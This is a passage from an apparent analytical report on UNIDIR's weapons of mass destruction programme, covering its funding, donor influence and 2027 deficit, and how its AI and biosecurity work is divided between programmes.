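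Much less information about the programme's funding is available after 2024. UNIDIR's online summaries of the programme's nine publications from January 2025 to April 2026 list no funders, although the full reports may. One of the nine, on cyberattacks against biological laboratories, belongs to the Watchtower, which the EU agreed to support (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

Effective Giving does not appear in the donor tables for 2024 or 2025, although UNIDIR credited it with funding work throughout 2024. Most likely, UNIDIR recorded the money in an earlier year and was still spending it. If so, the main known source of funding for the programme's biological work may have run out, and UNIDIR has not said publicly who replaced it.

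In a footnote to its accounts, UNIDIR reported one loss, an expected fall of about $400,000 in grants and transfers during 2025, which it attributed to the "unexpected suspension" of the project behind its database of national BWC laws. The suspension came in the same months as the American freeze, but UNIDIR did not name the funder or give a reason, so it is unclear whether the two are connected. The database was still on the programme's web page in January 2026, but it will lose much of its value if nobody pays to update it as countries amend their laws.

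### Can donors steer the research?

Because 93 per cent of donor money is earmarked, there is reason to worry that governments buy the research they want. UNIDIR's safeguards include its statute's ban on outside instructions and its board's yearly review of the work plan. The institute has also revised its principles for dealing with private donors, though private and other non-state donors together provided only 2 per cent of donor income in 2024. Its publications carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' own and may differ from those of sponsors.

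These rules mostly concern researchers' conclusions, and there is little sign that donors interfere with those. China has long wanted a legally binding system for verifying the BWC, and it helped to pay for a primer on verification. Yet in a briefing funded by Effective Giving the following year, Revill suggested that a traditional inspection system was only one option and that others might cost less and address members' concerns better. The companion report presented the views of Russian and American experts together and did not try to resolve their disagreements. China's contributions, at $20,000 in each of the last two years, are also too small to buy much influence.

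Donors have much more influence over which subjects UNIDIR studies. Japan was leading a diplomatic effort to start talks on the fissile material treaty when it paid for UNIDIR's paper on the treaty. Podvig's paper set out several options, including a treaty that would require states to eliminate existing stocks, so it did not promote a single position. But Japan got a respected study of a subject it wanted other governments to discuss. An equally important topic without a rich sponsor may get no paper. The board can approve a plan that includes such a topic, but it cannot make anyone fund it.

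None of this is improper, and the donors disagree enough that no one of them can set the whole agenda. Germany, the largest single donor in 2024, gave about a quarter of the voluntary contributions. There is less protection in chemical and biological research, because a single private organisation, Effective Giving, supported all of it in 2023 and 2024. Effective Giving has no seat in the Working Group and no treaty position to defend, so its support is less awkward than a government's would be. But UNIDIR could better answer concerns about donor influence if it published a list of donors for each programme, with amounts.

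Donors' greatest power is that they can stop paying. The American funding freeze affected six posts within weeks, and the suspension of the database interrupted a project that UNIDIR described as a success. UNIDIR's safeguards for its independence can't prevent this, because they don't oblige governments to renew grants.

### Austerity, UN80 and the 2027 deficit

UNIDIR responded to the fall in income by freezing new posts, shortening contracts for vacant ones, limiting travel to essential trips and taking no more office space. It is also leaving the deputy director's post empty. Some costs have still risen, including the rent on its offices in the Palais des Nations, which more than doubled in 2025 to $130,000 a year.

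The UN80 reforms create further uncertainty because they include plans to bring UNIDIR's work closer to UNODA's. Closer ties could save money on administration and reduce duplication, particularly on the BWC, but researchers who answered to UNODA might hesitate to publish an option that a powerful member state disliked. UNIDIR is also reviewing where its staff should be located. Moving researchers away from Geneva would save on salaries and rent, but they would lose the daily contact with diplomats that the programme's briefings depend on.

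UNIDIR projects revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million for 2027, a deficit of $4.2 million. Its recent projections have been much too pessimistic. In 2025 it expected a deficit of $5.8 million for 2026, but by July 2026 it was projecting a small surplus, after the EU gave $3.2 million and a Geneva foundation $1.2 million in the first three months of the year. UNIDIR calls its 2027 figures conservative, and further pledges will probably narrow the gap. It also asks for more than it expects to spend. UNIDIR's *Funding and support* gives its needs for 2026 as $16.9 million, the higher of two budgets it drew up, while its projected spending was $14.0 million.

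If the deficit were as large as projected, UNIDIR could cover it from its balance, which would fall to $6.4 million. A second such year would leave about $2.2 million, roughly the minimum reserve the institute aims to hold. The WMD Programme could run short of money even before then, because much of the balance is money that donors have restricted to other work. UNIDIR could not, for example, use a grant for small arms or cybersecurity to keep paying a biological weapons researcher.

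## How is work on AI divided between the two programmes?

The Security and Technology Programme works on military AI, and the WMD Programme works on how AI affects biological weapons and the BWC. The division is clear for military AI but less so for biology, where the two programmes have written together and share an EU-funded project, the Watchtower. Since June 2026 UNIDIR has also had a Centre of Excellence on AI, which it describes as the umbrella for all its work on AI and security.

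### Military AI

The Security and Technology Programme, which has about twice as many posts as the WMD Programme, produces most of UNIDIR's AI work. In 2025 it held the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, which drew more than 500 people to Geneva and another 6,000 online, a record for the institute. In its *Call for financial contributions* (2026) for the second conference, UNIDIR claimed that the first had reached over half a million people. That figure presumably counts people who saw something about the conference on social media.

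Participants could also use the conference in Geneva to work on their replies to the UN Secretary-General, who had asked for views on the military use of AI before the General Assembly's disarmament committee took up a resolution on it. The programme also held consultations in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East ahead of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series of meetings where governments discuss principles for military AI. At the summit, UNIDIR launched a proposed framework for how companies should behave when they work on military AI.

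The programme's AI Policy Portal maps governments' AI policies and is available in several languages. UNIDIR reported that this portal and a similar one on cybersecurity had more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users in 2025. That is about one view per user, so most users probably visited only once.

Giacomo Persi Paoli headed the programme until at least June 2026. In July 2026, UNIDIR reported that the programme's head works from New York and helps to cover the institute's vacant liaison post there. The current staff list, UNIDIR's *Security and Technology*, lists Persi Paoli as a fellow and Francesca Bosco as acting head. UNIDIR's *Francesca Bosco* lists her previous work on technology and security at the World Economic Forum and the UN's crime research institute, but does not give her location.

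### Briefing diplomats on AI and biology

The BWC already bans biological weapons designed with AI, because Article I applies whatever tools the makers used. Governments still need to know whether AI makes such weapons easier to develop, whether they would notice in time, and how to reduce the danger without holding back medicine.

In November 2025 UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit began a series of online briefings on these questions for BWC members. According to UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention*, the series is meant to put scientists in touch with diplomats and turn technical trends into policy options. It also supports the "Friends of the Chair" on science and technology, the delegates who help the Working Group's chair with that topic.

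| Date | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | AI biodesign tools | Cassidy Nelson (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Sana Zakaria (RAND Europe), Geoffrey Otim (SynBio Africa), Yensi Flores Bueso (University College Cork) |
| 4 December 2025 | Cyberbiosecurity | Louison Mazeaud (UNODA), Zia Ashraf (Government College University, Faisalabad), Julius Trajano (Nanyang Technological University), Ryan Teo (University of Birmingham) |
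| 5 February 2026 | Frontier AI | Cecil Abungu (University of Cambridge), Hamza Chaudhry (Future of Life Institute), Friederike Grosse-Holz (EU AI Office), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

AI biodesign tools are programs that help scientists design molecules or engineer organisms. A drug company can use them to look for a treatment, but others might misuse them. The November panel discussed what the tools can do, how people might misuse them and how governments are responding, according to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025). The panellists also made recommendations, but UNIDIR's written summary does not list them.

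The February session dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A few large companies control most of them, so a government can at least identify whom to regulate, whereas many specialised biology tools come from universities and are free to download.

UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) names benefits for health, science and international cooperation, and describes the risk only in general terms, as new challenges for governing biosecurity under the BWC. The speakers considered three responses: risk-based governance, which would put stricter duties on more dangerous systems; anticipatory oversight, which would look for problems before they cause harm; and international cooperation. UNIDIR wanted these measures to leave room for peaceful biology and to support Article X, the convention's promise of cooperation. This matters politically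 because governments that already resent the denial of export licences may see limits on AI tools as another such restriction.

None of the three ideas is concrete enough for BWC members to adopt. Members would first have to decide, for instance, who judges which systems are dangerous and what happens to a developer in a country outside the convention. Neither AI panel included anyone from a company that builds frontier systems, although these companies decide who can use their systems and run many of the safety tests. The panels did bring Chinese, African and European perspectives to a subject that American and British organisations often dominate.

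### The August session on practical tools

UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held an event in Geneva on 21 August 2026, during the Working Group's ninth session and a day after their dialogue on a scientific advisory body. According to UNIDIR (2026), the speakers presented tools that exist or are in development. Two of the projects dealt directly with AI.

The first was the Risk Index Observatory run by RAND, an American research organisation. It grades AI-enabled biological tools, such as protein-design software, by risk. The aim is to spot dangerous capabilities early while sparing responsible researchers from blanket restrictions. A shared scale would help governments discuss these tools in the same terms. But the index has no legal force, the BWC has no body that could act on a high score, and a tool is very difficult to withdraw once scientists have downloaded it.

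Researchers on VERIBIO, a project at two universities in Hamburg, are testing an AI model to help with verification. It checks whether the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process matches the expected one. A mismatch could mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that makes a harmful agent. The researchers want the system to protect confidential details of the process, which would address one of the main commercial objections to inspections.

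The research is at an early stage, and governments would have to agree to have the equipment in their factories. It would reveal nothing about sites that a government had not declared. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, so inspectors would still need a way to investigate it. Still, this is one of the few ideas in UNIDIR's AI work that could make the BWC easier to verify.

The other tools did not depend on AI. The World Health Organization has a questionnaire that helps countries and laboratories find gaps in their own controls. VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, and King's College London had borrowed a method from nuclear safeguards, in which analysts map the routes to a weapon and the signs each step would leave. They tested monitoring measures against hypothetical biological cases and found that the BWC's existing confidence-building measures left gaps.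 IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, offers an open-source system that companies making DNA to order can use to screen requests. Screening also matters for AI policy, because someone has to make a harmful design before it can do any damage.

### Cyberbiosecurity

Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data and laboratories from cyberattack. UNIDIR's main work on it is *Cyberbiosecurity*, a September 2025 paper by Louison Mazeaud, then of the WMD Programme, and Andraz Kastelic, who coordinates cyber research in the Security and Technology Programme. They argue that the risk is growing because biology increasingly depends on networks. Researchers can now book experiments in "cloud labs", where robots do the work with no one in the room. The world also has an estimated 51 laboratories at the highest safety level, with 18 more under way or planned.

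The harm could be as minor as false readings from a farm's sensors or as serious as a medicine spoiled by interference with the factory that makes it. Negotiators in the UN's cybersecurity talks have touched on the problem, but BWC members have given it little attention. Mazeaud and Kastelic suggest that experts first agree on what the term covers, and that the Working Group then discuss it under science and technology, where members could exchange good practice.

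That modest recommendation is probably right. A cyberattack that shuts a vaccine plant can do great harm without anyone making a biological weapon, so the cybersecurity talks are the right place for much of the subject. The BWC is more relevant where an attack might give someone access to dangerous biological material or information. Mazeaud had moved to UNODA by the time she presented the paper to BWC members in December 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Cyberbiosecurity* (2025).

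### The Watchtower

The Watchtower project paid for the cyberbiosecurity paper, and UNIDIR runs the technical briefs as part of the same project. The EU is giving the project €1,671,615 over 36 months, according to the list of disarmament grants in the *Annex to the 2025 Annual Progress Report*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That is about €557,000 a year for work on conventional, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on digital technology, so the part available for biology is small.

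The main activity the EU funds under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/529* (2025) is horizon scanning, a continuous search for early-stage scientific developments that could matter for disarmament. UNIDIR is to publish its findings in up to eight compendiums. For each weapons field, it also promises one research paper, up to two online briefings and one dialogue between experts and governments every year. UNIDIR records the briefing presentations but not the questions and answers, so that diplomats can speak more freely.

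UNIDIR also planned three expert networks, one each for conventional, nuclear, and chemical and biological weapons. Under the EU decision, a UNIDIR researcher who specialises in the field manages each network. The members help choose topics and review UNIDIR's drafts, and UNIDIR may hire them to lead projects. Jonathan Forman, a science adviser at an American national laboratory, and Una Jakob co-chair the chemical and biological network. That network's manager would most naturally come from the WMD Programme, but UNIDIR does not name the managers on the project's page.

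Under the decision, UNIDIR must also take particular care to "avoid interference with ongoing negotiations" on formal science review bodies, and must not duplicate existing ones. The BWC's proposed science mechanism is an obvious example of what the EU had in mind.

Interference is harder to define. In August 2026 UNIDIR held its dialogue on the design of a BWC advisory body while delegations were still negotiating the text for one. The Implementation Support Unit, which services the talks, co-hosted the dialogue, and this suggests that its staff thought the event would help. Participants also discussed a hybrid design already proposed in the negotiations. But UNIDIR had proposed a hybrid in 2021, so a delegation that opposed the idea could reasonably doubt that the institute was a neutral host. UNIDIR promises to take care, which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

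In return, UNIDIR reports to the EU every quarter and must offer it a part in every event, such as opening remarks or a place on a panel. The same decision describes the research as independent, and there is no sign that the EU has tried to change any findings. The EU's visibility could still be awkward in the BWC talks, where the United States has objected to a trust fund that could accept EU money.

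UNIDIR expects the project to end in 2028. If the 2027 review conference creates a scientific body for the BWC, the Watchtower's chemical and biological network could support it for its first year or so. If the conference fails, the network may be one of the few standing groups of scientists following these questions for BWC diplomats, but its funding would be about to run out. The EU decision says the network should outlast the grant but provides no money for that.

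### The Centre of Excellence and biology

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the day before the second Global Conference. The Geneva-based centre is a permanent platform for research, dialogue and training. Robin Geiss said in UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) that governments and others were putting plenty of effort into AI, but in separate forums with too little contact between them. Persi Paoli said the centre would also work more with industry and produce guidance for national strategies on AI and defence.

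The centre's remit includes biology. Persi Paoli listed biosecurity among the centre's first research priorities, alongside cybersecurity, proliferation and AI agents that act with little supervision. Its page, UNIDIR (2026), also lists weapons of mass destruction among the centre's subjects.

There is little sign so far that the centre does much biological work, and it serves more as an umbrella for work on military AI. All eight members of its team belong to the Security and Technology Programme, and only one has a second affiliation, with Integrated Approaches. On its website, UNIDIR (2026) lists the Global Conference, a roundtable on AI ethics, the framework for industry and the AI Policy Portal under the centre, but lists the BWC technical briefs under events. The centre is only a few months old, so this could change.

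UNIDIR has said little about how it pays for the centre. On the morning of the launch, it held a briefing with Switzerland and Pakistan and used it to invite offers of support (UNIDIR, 2026). Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, was due to speak at the evening reception with representatives of what UNIDIR (2026) called its "founding partners". Taking part in these events does not prove that a government gave money.

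According to the accounts, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva gave UNIDIR $1.2 million in early 2026. The timing and location suggest the gift may have been for a centre that opened in Geneva that June, but UNIDIR does not state the gift's purpose or connect the two.

### Does one programme follow the technology and the other the treaty?

One interpretation is that the Security and Technology Programme works on AI in whatever field it is used, while the WMD Programme works on the BWC and the other weapons treaties. The staffing of the military AI work and of the centre fits this well, as do UNIDIR's recent studies of BWC verification, which Revill led.

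Several cases do not fit this division. The cyberbiosecurity paper had an author from each programme and carries a WMD Programme publication number, but UNIDIR counts cyberbiosecurity as part of the Security and Technology Programme's cyber work in the Director's Report. The Security and Technology Programme has also published on biology itself, including a 2020 report on the life sciences and, according to UNIDIR (2026), later work on biotechnology trends relevant to non-proliferation.

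The Watchtower is the largest exception. It exists mainly to serve disarmament treaties, but staff from Security and Technology have represented it in public. Gosia Loj, then the programme's deputy head, and Federico Mantellassi, a researcher, introduced it in New York in October 2025, according to UNODA's *UNIDIR launches ‘Science and Technology Watchtower’ project*. Mantellassi was also due to present it in Brussels the following March, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Monitoring the frontiers of innovation* (2026). Security and Technology staff probably have this role because the Watchtower succeeded an earlier EU-funded project at UNIDIR on emerging technologies.

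The Security and Technology Programme also does a lot of work for negotiators. UNIDIR helped the chair of a UN working group on cybersecurity run an exercise for more than 130 national contacts from some 80 states, and its AI consultations contributed to a summit of governments. Each programme therefore serves its own set of diplomats. The Security and Technology Programme works with those who discuss military AI and cybersecurity, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme works with those who negotiate about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Cyberbiosecurity comes up in both sets of talks, so it makes sense that both programmes worked on it.

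Sarah Ruth Opatowski works for both programmes and for the Middle East project, which has studied the effects of AI in the region. Integrated Approaches has analysed what AI means for the UN's agenda on women, peace and security.

UNIDIR does not appear to have published a formal rule for dividing AI work between the programmes. The closest thing to one is the EU's requirement that a specialist in each weapons field manage the relevant Watchtower network. UNIDIR planned to write research agendas for individual programmes in the first half of 2026, and these may set out the division more clearly. On its website, UNIDIR labels the August event on practical tools "Cross-Programme".

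A diplomat with a question about AI and biological weapons could therefore reasonably write to either programme. For the cyberbiosecurity briefing, UNIDIR gave one contact from each programme, Clarisse Bertherat and Mantellassi. The only contact for both AI briefings was the moderator, Clarissa Rios Rojas, who works for the Implementation Support Unit.
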